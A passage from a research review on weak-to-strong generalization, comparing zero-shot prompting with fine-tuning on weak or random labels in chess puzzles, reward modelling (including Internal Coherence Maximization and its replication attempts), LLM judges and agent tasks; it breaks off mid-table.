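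They also repeated the bootstrapping method, in which each trained student supervises the next. This raised Qwen3-14B from 38.1% to 39.1% without the filter and from 44.1% to 48.2% with it. The unfiltered gain is much smaller than the OpenAI results might suggest, but the range of model sizes was also much narrower, and direct training on the weakest supervisor's labels had already recovered most of the gap.

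One prompt gave a strong baseline and the other scored 0.0%, but the two results come from different models as well as different notations, so notation may not explain the whole gap. The OpenAI models had certainly trained on chess games, and the largest were trained with far more computation than any model in the table. Nobody has published a comparison that gives one model, without fine-tuning, the same puzzles in both notations.

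### Reinforcement learning and the effect of notation

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared notations during training in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* They trained three base models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning on Lichess puzzles. The prompt describes the board in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code for a position, and lists every legal move. The model reasons in text and then picks a move.

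The experiments used two kinds of reward. The sparse reward is 1 if the move is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move. That network solves 95.4% of the test puzzles by itself. The dense reward generally worked better, and the sparse one failed completely with two of the three models. This is probably because training compares eight attempts at the same puzzle, so if none of them is right, the sparse reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

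Models trained with the dense reward also beat versions fine-tuned directly on the best moves. But every model levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, against 60–80% for human experts. The scoring here is stricter than in the table above, because the model had to get every move of the solution right, not just the first. Fine-tuning the models first on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 did not raise the plateau, and Llama3.1-8B did worse after it.

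Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lack chess knowledge from pretraining and that reinforcement learning cannot make up for it. As evidence, they gave the three base models and their instruction-tuned versions a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position in FEN. All six scored 0.0%. When asked to choose between two candidate moves, the instruction-tuned models scored 52–54%, barely above chance.

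The second result is good evidence for the instruction-tuned models, but the base models' scores are harder to interpret. Llama3.1-8B scored 12.7% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Ignorance of chess can't explain a score that far below chance, so most of its answers were probably unreadable. The first test also counts a position as wrong if a single character is off, so a model could score 0.0% whether it was totally confused or made only small mistakes. The explanation is plausible for models of this size, but these tests don't separate missing knowledge from trouble with the output format as well as the authors suggest.

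There is also some evidence that language models can learn a lot of chess after pretraining. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on FEN positions paired with the best move and report an Elo of 1788 in full games against Stockfish. This suggests that the plateau Hwang and colleagues reported is not a general limit on what training can add, which is consistent with their claim because it is about reinforcement learning alone.

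The trained models gave similar results whether the board was written in FEN, PGN or both, but the notation for moves mattered a great deal. Models learned from standard notation, such as "Nf3", but did much worse with UCI, a computer notation that gives only the starting and ending squares, as in "g1f3". Without the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing useful.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that standard notation is more common in pretraining data. Another possible reason is that standard notation marks captures with "x", checks with "+" and checkmate with "#", while UCI has none of these marks. A list of legal moves in standard notation therefore shows any immediate checkmate. In one of their published examples, a trained three-billion-parameter model wrongly locates Black's king in the centre instead of the corner, but still plays the correct move, which is marked "#". These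 models may have solved some of the puzzles with very little chess skill.

### Better prompts and current models

Tests with full games show that a prompt can change a chat model's play considerably. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play against Stockfish on its easier levels. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), only OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. That model continues a text, whereas most of OpenAI's newer models take input as a conversation.

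A week later Dynomight had a partial explanation, which Willison (2024) summarises in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. According to this explanation, a completion model naturally produces good next moves, and recasting the game as a chat makes them much worse. With a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older model. The two most helpful changes were including three solved examples and having the model repeat the whole list of moves before adding its own, which in effect puts the game record immediately before the next move. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found those results less convincing than the prompting results.

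GPT-4o thus played poorly in the first test largely because of the prompt. An earlier post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, similarly reported that with the right prompt, ChatGPT played at around 1000 Elo from the move list alone and made legal moves for the first 20 to 30 moves.

The chat format is only part of the explanation. Rauno points out in *Rauno's Shortform* that the gap between base and chat models is much smaller outside OpenAI's models. Base models from other companies mostly played badly too, so a good prompt seems to work only if the model's pretraining included enough chess. The same post cites tests by Adam Karvonen in which many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from illegal moves. A single illegal move can lose a game that the model was otherwise playing well, so win rate may reflect how reliably a model tracks the board more than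 how well it chooses moves.

Models still make illegal moves in 2026. ChessBench, a site run by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, measures how well language models play chess. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, July 2026) discusses the site's results, rates current models as barely at novice level, and attributes this to their failure to keep track of the pieces. A Claude model wrote the post's summary, so the summary is weak evidence for the details. Full games also require accurate tracking over dozens of moves, which a single puzzle does not, so a model that loses track by move 40 might still solve many puzzles zero-shot.

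## Reward modelling

Companies that build chatbots usually train a reward model to predict which of two replies people would prefer. The model scores each reply with a single number, and the company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The labels come from people who read a conversation, compare two replies and pick the better one. A random guess agrees with them half the time, as on the yes/no language tasks, but a comparison has no correct answer apart from what people prefer, and people often disagree.

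### How a reward model compares two replies

Burns and colleagues used comparisons on which OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's reward models. Their model reads the conversation with one reply and gives it a score, then does the same with the other reply. The difference between the scores gives a probability:

$$P(c_2 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(s(d, c_2) - s(d, c_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

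Here d is the conversation, c₁ and c₂ are the two replies, and s is the score. If the replies score 0.5 and 1.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model gives the second reply a 73% chance of being the preferred one. Scores of 100.5 and 101.5 would give the same probability, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the difference.

A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Burns and colleagues replaced this layer with one that has a single output, and copied its starting weights from those for an arbitrary token. Before training, a reply's score is just the score for that token coming next. This is unrelated to the reply's quality, so the untrained reward model's accuracy can't serve as a zero-shot baseline.

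On the yes/no language tasks, the classifier's two outputs started from the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", which were also used as answers in the zero-shot prompts. The classifier is therefore already close to a prompted model before training. Fine-tuning improves on roughly the prompted model's answer, a starting point that reward-model training lacks.

Researchers can test zero-shot prompting on preferences by putting both replies in one prompt and asking the model which is better. Burns and colleagues report zero-shot scores for the language tasks and for chess, but none for reward modelling. Their reward-modelling results therefore don't show whether prompting fails, though people sometimes cite them as a case where it does and weak labels help.

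### Weak labels in the OpenAI experiment

The supervisor trained on half of the comparisons and labelled the other half with probabilities from the formula above. The student trained on those labels for one pass. In these 2023 experiments, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. These were by far the weakest results of the three settings. If a supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 75%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 61.5%.

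That student could still perform much better or much worse than the prompted model, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which, because the comparisons and models are proprietary.

Burns and colleagues list the gap in results between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. Part of the problem was that the student began to copy its supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the single pass through the training data. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about five percentage points, but identifying when to stop requires the correct labels.

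A larger improvement came from training that used no preference labels. Before training the student on the weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and of every candidate reply, including the ones people had ranked worst. This step, which they call generative fine-tuning, is ordinary language-model training on relevant text. It raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling in this comparison had the same extra training, so the gain isn't just because the student had seen more text.

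Combining generative fine-tuning with the best stopping point raised PGR to 30 to 40%, about as high as on the other tasks. This figure does not show what weak labels alone can achieve, because finding the best stopping point requires correct labels, which the experiment assumes are unavailable. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and include it only to show how much better a method could do.

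Burns and colleagues tried generative fine-tuning because training on conversations might make the quality of a reply more salient, meaning easier for the model to pick out. Further training on online reviews similarly leads a model to represent whether a review is positive or negative, even though nobody labels the reviews. The result fits this idea, but some of the replies may have come from people or from stronger models, so the student could instead have learned from them what a good reply looks like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only.

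### A base model at chance on preferences

Wen and colleagues include the comparison with prompting that the OpenAI experiment lacks. Their paper, first released in June 2025, tests Llama 3.1 70B on Alpaca, a set of user requests with two replies each. Each prompt contains a request, both replies and a claim that one reply is more helpful and harmless than the other, and the model continues with "True" or "False". In one example, the user wants a sudoku puzzle. One reply says a puzzle is attached, and the other explains how a sudoku grid works.

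The base model scored about 50% with zero-shot prompting, the same as guessing. Wen and colleagues used a highly optimised prompt, but its purpose was to make base models act as general assistants, not to judge other assistants. The stray space in their prompts probably explains little of the failure, since removing it improved zero-shot accuracy only slightly.

The experiment compared labels from several sources. Alpaca's training labels come from one human annotator per comparison. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, provided another set. The base model also labelled the comparisons, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The correct labels for the test were the majority vote of four people.

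| Source of labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot prompt) | about 50% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| One human annotator per comparison | 65.5% |
| The model's own labels from ICM | 68.0% |

This is the clearest published case of the pattern in reward modelling. Fine-tuning on labels from single annotators beats zero-shot prompting by about 15 points. The prompted model agrees with the majority no more often than chance, so this is also a strict case as long as a single annotator does better than chance.

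The differences among the trained models are less certain. On 933 test examples, a gap of 2.5 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2.2 points, though the standard error would be smaller if the two models made mostly the same mistakes. The June 2025 version calls ICM's advantage over human labels substantial, which these numbers hardly support. Wen and colleagues also report that ICM labels worked about as well as correct ones.

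Llama's official chat model did worse than the fine-tuned base model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in their short summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, that as far as they know, the chat model had not been trained directly on these tasks. Its general training on human preferences was evidently not enough to match four Alpaca annotators.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

ICM looks for a set of labels that makes sense as a whole to the base model. It scores a set of labelled examples D like this:

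$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other examples and their labels}) - (\text{contradictions})$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label given all the others. If every label follows one rule that the model has learned, such as "the more helpful reply wins", each label should be easy to predict from the rest. The other term counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" in Alpaca.

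The best set of labels is too expensive to find exactly, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and removes any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, usually one with a logical link to an example it has already labelled. It can also return to an old example and change its label.
3. It puts the other labelled examples in the prompt and gives the chosen example the label that the model finds most likely.
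4. It looks for contradictions. For each contradictory pair, it tries every consistent combination of labels and adopts the best one if that raises U.
5. It compares U before and after. If U rose, the change stays. If U fell by an amount Δ, the change stays only with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines over time.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the examples have labels, and then the researchers fine-tune the model on the labelled examples. The temperature T lets the search make some bad moves early on, so it doesn't get stuck with its first few guesses. With the published settings, T starts at 10, and the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 5. After a thousand steps, T is about 1.3 and that chance is about 2%.

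The repair in step 4 is necessary because contradictions lower the score only slightly. Suppose the model can guess each of four labels with probability 0.8. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the first term is 50 × 4 × ln 0.8, or about −45. If the model guessed at chance, the term would be about −139. Each contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two, so without the repair the search would accept several contradictions in exchange for more predictable labels.

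Without the consistency rule, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca claim the same label. Such labels are useless, but they are the most predictable, because if every label is "True", the model can easily predict that the next one is too. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rarely happened, and dropping the rule did only moderate harm.

### Why a prompt can score exactly 50%

This tendency to give every claim the same label suggests that the zero-shot failure may come from a bias towards one answer word, as in the earlier example of a model that calls every claim false. Each Alpaca comparison appears as two claims, one the reverse of the other. Suppose the model's log-odds for "True" are the sum of its judgement of the replies, q, and the bias, b. The log-odds are then q + b for "A is better than B" and −q + b for the reverse. If q is 0.4 and b is −1.2, they are −0.8 and −1.6,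 so the model answers "False" to both claims and is right about exactly one.

If the bias is larger than the judgement on every pair, the model scores exactly 50%. Subtracting one log-odds value from the other leaves 2q, which is 0.8 here, so the model then prefers A. A reward model does a similar subtraction whenever it compares two replies.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested a method based on this subtraction. They compared the untrained model's scores for the two claims, labelled the higher-scoring one "True" and the other "False", and fine-tuned the model on those labels. They did this in batches of 512, using the partly trained model to label each new batch. The method nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels at the training-set size that Wen and colleagues had used.

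The untrained model's judgements must have contained some information about which reply people would prefer, even though its answers looked like guesses, because making random judgements consistent would not have produced useful labels. Bias may not have caused the whole failure, though, since some of the improvement could have come during fine-tuning. A direct test would be to count how often the prompted model gives both claims the same answer. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that prompts with a single randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correctly labelled examples.

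Alpaca has more than ten times as many labelled comparisons as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the accuracy of models fine-tuned on correct labels rose by around ten points. Most of their self-labelling methods did not improve, and the accuracy of some fell to between 50 and 55% within two passes through the data. They did not test ICM at this size. The finding that a model's own labels are as good as correct ones may therefore hold only for small training sets.

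### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to run ICM on Alpaca, using the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had finished a batch of 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. ICM is supposed to work without correct labels, so its users couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there.

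ICM was also slow. Each step recalculates how well the model can guess every existing label, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end processors. A simpler method, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples in the next round's prompt, took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples.

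There is some evidence on the other side. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own results, and one of them replicated the findings on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four open base models. On a sample of about 2,000 everyday judgements, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, including one whose zero-shot accuracy was barely above chance.

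One of their tasks resembles reward modelling, because the model has to say which of two described situations is more pleasant. ICM helped least on this task. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from 52% to 60% and Llama 3.1 70B from 76% to 82%, whereas on everyday moral judgements the smaller model went from 65% to 86%. Prompted base models don't always fail on pairwise comparisons, as the larger model's 76% shows.

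ICM seems to work for some teams and not others, so its score on Alpaca is less reliable than the rest of the table above. The evidence for the pattern doesn't depend on that score, because ordinary human labels and self-labelling methods much simpler than ICM beat the zero-shot prompt by a wide margin.

Real preference data may be harder for all of these methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. They had changed one solution, chosen at random, for instance by adding extra punctuation or saying that a character agreed with it. Self-labelling methods did worse when the added feature was especially noticeable to the model. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt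 asked about factual accuracy.

They did not test preferences between replies. Replies differ in length, tone and confidence, and a model that labels its own data could easily learn to judge by one of those instead of by quality. Human labels can have the same problem, because hurried annotators may also favour the longer or more confident reply.

### Reward models for Claude

Wen and colleagues also used ICM on data used for Anthropic's chatbots. In the first version of the paper, they labelled 6,000 comparisons with ICM and trained an initial reward model on them. They used that model to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 comparisons, then trained the final reward model on that set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels.

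They then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons between the two, as judged by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both assistants were far worse than the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on much more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

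Production conversations can be thousands of tokens long, so few fit in one prompt. Wen and colleagues developed a version of ICM that uses fine-tuning instead. The model first labels everything zero-shot, and its most confident answer in each group of linked claims overrides the others. The researchers then split the data into parts, fine-tune the model on all but one, use it to relabel the remaining part, and repeat. The method therefore starts with roughly the labels that Shrivastava and colleagues found nearly sufficient on Alpaca.

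ICM compares less well with human labels on Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model added in the revised paper, than on Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM, average accuracy on RewardBench was 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and both did better than when trained on 512 human labels. When the human-supervised reward models also had 5,000 labels, ICM was slightly ahead for Claude 3.5 Haiku and behind for Claude 4 Sonnet.

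The difference came largely from two difficult parts of the test, one on chat comparisons and one on mathematics. Most reward models were close to chance on these, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model's existing knowledge, which no self-labelling method can exceed. This explanation seems reasonable for mathematics, but the model may also have learned from the human labels what the test counts as a better answer.

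These experiments compare reward models with each other, not with a prompted Claude base model, so they don't show whether prompting would have failed.

### Prompted judges and trained reward models

Prompting a chat model to judge replies, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", is now common. The judges' scores show whether someone with a capable chat model still needs to train a separate reward model, but they don't measure what a base model can do zero-shot.

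In one of the more direct comparisons, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) combined the votes of all the strong models that had helped label its preference data and tested them as a single judge on seven benchmarks. The combined judge averaged 86.0%, while the best trained reward model, with only eight billion parameters, averaged 88.6%. On RewardBench the scores were 93.9% and 97.8%, and on its harder successor, RewardBench 2, they were 83.2% and 86.5%.

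The prompted judges' accuracy is clearly above chance, and the benefit of a trained reward model is small. The benefit also depends on the model, since a four-billion-parameter reward model in the same series averaged 77.8%, well below the judges. The team that built the reward models ran the comparison and had an interest in their winning, but it combined many judges for the baseline, which probably did better than a single judge would have.

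The judges beat the best reward model on JudgeBench and on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), where one reply is objectively right. The reward model did better on the part of PPE that uses human preferences and on most of the other benchmarks, which depend more on subjective taste. It was also better at ignoring differences in style.

One would expect this if the judges struggle mainly because the task is underspecified. A capable model can check a calculation without being told the standard of correctness, but whether people prefer a short, blunt reply or a long, friendly one depends on who they are.

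Some of the difference can also come from how researchers run the test. Judges often favour the first or the last reply they read. *J1* (2025), which trained Llama chat models to reason before giving a verdict, followed earlier work and tested each pair in only one random order on three of its benchmarks. A judge that always chose the first reply would score about 50%, however well it understood the replies. Asking in both orders and combining the answers would remove much of that bias without any training, just as comparing the two claims does on Alpaca.

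*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested four cheap ways to improve judges without training, using large, medium and small models on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. The examples cover factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, precise instructions and safety. Each has four replies, so a random choice picks the best one 25% of the time. The work was partly a response to an evaluation by Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who found that the reliability of judges varied substantially across 20 language tasks.

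Capable chat models therefore do not fail as zero-shot judges in the way that Llama 3.1 70B failed on Alpaca. The Skywork scores are more than a year old, and judges have presumably improved since. Trained reward models probably keep some advantage on taste and style, because even a more capable judge needs information about what a particular group of people likes.

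## Learning the format: output conventions and random labels

Format learning occurs when a model improves by learning what form of answer a task requires and which question to answer, without getting better at judging individual cases. The model might learn the output syntax, such as writing "True" instead of "Yes, that's right". Or it might recognise the task, for instance that it should judge whether a solution is correct rather than whether it is clearly written.

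A simple calculation can separate syntax from the rest. If the scorer marks every unreadable answer wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of readable answers} \times \text{accuracy on readable answers}$$

Suppose a prompted model gives a readable answer 30% of the time, and 80% of those answers are right, so it scores 24%. If fine-tuning makes all its answers readable and its score rises to 80%, the readable formatting explains the whole gain, provided that the questions it used to garble were no harder than the others. If the score rises to 90%, its readable answers have also become more accurate. That could still be format learning, because a model's readable answers also improve when it starts to answer the right question.

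If format learning explains why weak labels help, three predictions follow:

1. The gain arrives within a few examples, because a format is simple to learn.
2. The gain barely depends on correct labels, because a wrong "True" shows the format as well as a right one.
3. The gain carries over to other tasks with the same format.

A random-label control tests how much correct labels matter. Researchers give the model real examples from the task with randomly assigned labels, then measure how much of the improvement remains.

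### Random labels in few-shot prompts

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran this control on six language models, the largest being GPT-3, and on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in 16-example prompts with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. For nearly all the models, prompts with random labels still did clearly better than prompts with no examples.

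Four examples were enough for a large improvement, and beyond eight the scores hardly rose, whether the labels were correct or random. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, three of the four combinations of model and task kept at least 92% of the improvement, but the classification score of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, fell by nearly 10 points.

These are averages over many datasets, and some datasets behaved differently. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news sentences. Several models also did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much on those datasets.

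*What In-Context Learning “Learns” In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways examples can help. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify the task and then applies what it learned in pretraining, so the labels don't have to be correct. In task learning, it learns a new relation between inputs and labels from the examples. Across GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, task recognition did not improve with model size or more examples, while task learning appeared only in larger models and kept improving with more examples. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* reports that the two abilities compete during pretraining.

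If Pan and colleagues are right, correct labels should matter more for more capable models and longer prompts than they did for most models from 2022. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) provides a check with two newer models on 17 classification tasks. The scores are macro-F1, the average across categories of a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The last column is the gain from random labels divided by the gain from correct ones.

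| Model and number of examples | Zero-shot | Random labels | Correct labels | Share kept with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 4 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 53.3 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 40.7 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 61.1 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 | 36.1 | 45.3 | 57.5 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 57.5 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B, 16 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 60.5 | 0.40 |

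Random labels still help in every row, but with 16 examples Llama-3-8B scores 17 points lower with random labels than with correct ones, a much larger gap than the 0 to 5 points found in 2022. The share also varies too much between rows for any single row to be a good estimate.

Random labels greatly reduced performance on tasks with many categories. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on two datasets, one with 28 emotions and the other with 77 kinds of banking query. The model averaged 21.4 zero-shot, 4.5 with four randomly labelled examples and 2.5 with sixteen. Sixteen correctly labelled examples raised the average to 29.1. A random label is wrong half the time on a balanced yes/no task but 96% of the time with 28 categories, so most of the examples in the prompt are mislabelled.

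The content of the examples also matters when the answer is a worked solution. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored 44.3% zero-shot and 55.0% with correct worked examples. Examples with invalid reasoning still helped slightly, giving 48.8%. Examples with steps out of order lowered the score to 25.9%, and examples with irrelevant reasoning lowered it to 3.9%. A model copies an example's incoherence along with its layout, so format and content can't be cleanly separated in long answers.

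### How much of the gain on true-or-false tasks needs correct labels

Shrivastava and colleagues tested random labels on the datasets of Wen and colleagues, which include the clearest strict case of the pattern in reward modelling. They gave Llama 3.1 base models real training examples, half labelled "True" and half "False" at random. Two such examples recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples.

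The results differ by dataset:

- On Alpaca, as noted earlier, one randomly labelled example came within a point of correct labels.
- On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 13 points over zero-shot.
- On GSM8K, where the model judges whether a given solution is correct, four raised it by about 10 points, to about 61%. Accuracy with random labels went no higher, while correct labels took it to about 68% with 16 examples.
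- On the task of judging which blog post a man wrote, random labels did significantly worse than zero-shot.

The GSM8K figures put zero-shot accuracy at about 51%, which is close to guessing. The share of the gain that needs no correct labels is therefore

$$\frac{61 - 51}{68 - 51} = \frac{10}{17} \approx 0.59$$

All three scores are approximate, so the share could be a few points higher or lower. The remaining seven points depend on labels that are better than chance. The curves also fit the distinction between recognising a task and learning it, since scores stopped rising after four examples with random labels but were still rising at sixteen with correct ones.

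On the blog posts, by contrast, zero-shot accuracy was already within about three points of the accuracy with many correct labels. The prompt alone was evidently enough to specify the task, so the examples could add little information about format, but their wrong labels could still mislead the model.

The scorer in these experiments compares only the model's scores for "True" and "False", so the model can't lose points for writing something else. Min and colleagues likewise chose the most probable of the permitted labels. Random labels helped in both sets of experiments even though the scoring rule had already removed most of the syntax problem, so it would be wrong to conclude that 59% of the GSM8K gain came from learning syntax.

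Random labels may have helped by correcting a bias towards one answer word. A prompt that shows as many "True" labels as "False" ones could move a misplaced cut-off between the two answers, much as calibration does. The balance need not be exact, since Shrivastava and colleagues got similar results when they chose each label independently. Measuring AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, would test this explanation.

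Shrivastava and colleagues suggest another reason: examples make the concepts in a task more salient even when the labels are random. Seeing several solutions to mathematics problems, each marked true or false at random, might lead the model to attend to whether the arithmetic is right. In that case the model is using knowledge it already had, and researchers who rely on the random-label control would mistake this elicitation for learning the format.

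An experiment by Min and colleagues supports this. They kept the layout and the random labels but replaced the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups. The exception was MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on labelled examples from many tasks. The unrelated sentences showed the syntax just as well, so the lost points had come from seeing real inputs. A random-label control therefore measures all the improvement that needs no correct labels, which may include syntax, bias correction, task recognition and some elicitation.

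### From prompts to fine-tuning

All of these controls put random labels in a prompt. Fine-tuning on random labels is a harsher test. If half the labels are "True" whatever the case, and the model gives "True" a probability p, its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = ½. A long enough run therefore teaches the model to give every case even odds, and its answers lose any distinction it could make before. A benefit from format would show only early in the run, so researchers who use this control should report scores at several points during training.

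The chess results come closest to a random-label control, although the weak labels were a trained supervisor's moves rather than random ones. Qwen3-14B did almost as well on these mostly wrong labels as on correct ones, as we would expect if fine-tuning mainly teaches the output format. Format learning should also be fast, but two smaller Qwen models learned almost nothing from 500 puzzles, though those runs were also very short.

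Indirect evidence suggests that format learning can carry over to other tasks. After training on datasets that did not overlap with the test sets, MetaICL lost less than one point when given random labels. Min and colleagues think the extra training led it to rely on simple features such as the format and to ignore the pairing of inputs with labels. The result doesn't show how much of an accuracy gain would also carry over.

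The results for the chat models that Wen and colleagues tested are some evidence against a pure format explanation. If the fine-tuned base models had learned only the required format, chat models, which already follow format instructions, should have done about as well, but they did worse. But chat training can also change a model's judgements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the format. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on true-or-false judgements of mathematics solutions, without any Alpaca labels, and then measure its accuracy on Alpaca.

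### Arbitrary label words

When the answer words have no natural connection to the task, learning the format may require labels that are better than chance. Suppose "foo" means that a solution is correct and "bar" that it is incorrect, but the prompt doesn't include these definitions. A model that can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones 90% of the time still can't tell which word to use. If it guesses which word means "correct", its accuracy will be 50% on average.

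Random labels cannot tell it which word means what, but weak labels can. Suppose the weak labels are right 60% of the time and their errors are independent of the model's. Under the true meaning of the words, they will agree with the model's own judgements in

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 58\%$$

of cases. About 100 such labels are enough to identify the right meaning 95% of the time, whereas three correct labels would do. The student then scores 90% with a supervisor that scores 60%, up from 50% zero-shot. This would be a strict case with a gain of 40 points, and all that the student has learned is what two words mean.

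The same applies to the poems that Wen and colleagues labelled by whether they mention the sun. The rule appears only in how the poems are paired with labels, so random labels would not reveal it. A random-label control would therefore miss a gain that comes entirely from learning which question to answer. The control can understate format learning as well as overstate it.

Min and colleagues tested what the label words themselves contribute by replacing them with random English words. When the model predicted the label from the input, as in most prompts, it scored 5 to 16 points lower with these words than with random labels from the correct set, so knowing the permitted answers was a substantial part of the benefit. Random words in the usual layout could still be better than no labels at all. Prompts that listed only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples,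 or worse.

Models can get better at reading such conventions. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, on prompts in which symbols such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels. Without meaningful labels or instructions, a model has to infer the task from how the examples pair inputs with labels. This training improved performance on tasks outside the training set. The models had gained a general skill at learning from labelled examples rather than familiarity with one format.

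### Strict schemas and unusual outputs

Many applications require output in a strict schema, such as a JSON record (a standard text format for data) with fixed field names. One missing bracket can make the whole answer unreadable. If an answer has 20 places where the model can break the schema, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its answers are readable. Training on well-formed records could raise that share close to 100%, even if many of the values in those records were wrong.

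As the model generates output, software can also block any token that would break the schema. This removes the syntax problem without training, so it is a fairer zero-shot baseline than unrestricted output. If fine-tuning on weak labels still beats this baseline, the gain must come from better field values or from learning what the fields should contain.

An output format that looks strange to a researcher may be familiar to the model, so producing it does not always require a new skill. In *From Language to Pixels*, Falkenstein, Schuster and colleagues asked language models to draw basic shapes as grids of pixel values. The models produced meaningful grids, which Falkenstein and colleagues attribute to the models recognising similar formats from the training data, not learning the skill from the prompt. The chess results also fit this explanation, since the bare game record worked well as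 a prompt but the list of pieces and squares failed.

### Actions in interactive environments

An agent is a model that acts in several steps and sees the result of each one, so a syntax error can stop it from making progress. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model has to find and buy a product that matches a description. It can search by writing search[keywords] and press a button by writing click[value], where the value must be on the current list of buttons. An invalid action does nothing, so a model that instead writes a sensible sentence about what it would buy could fail to make any progress.

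Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, trained agents in WebShop, ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments) and AlfWorld (household tasks). The weak supervisor, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, attempted each training task several times. The researchers merged its attempts into a tree, searched for the most successful paths and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. The scores below are average rewards out of 100.

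| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B supervisor | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| 13B, untrained | not reported | not reported | not reported |
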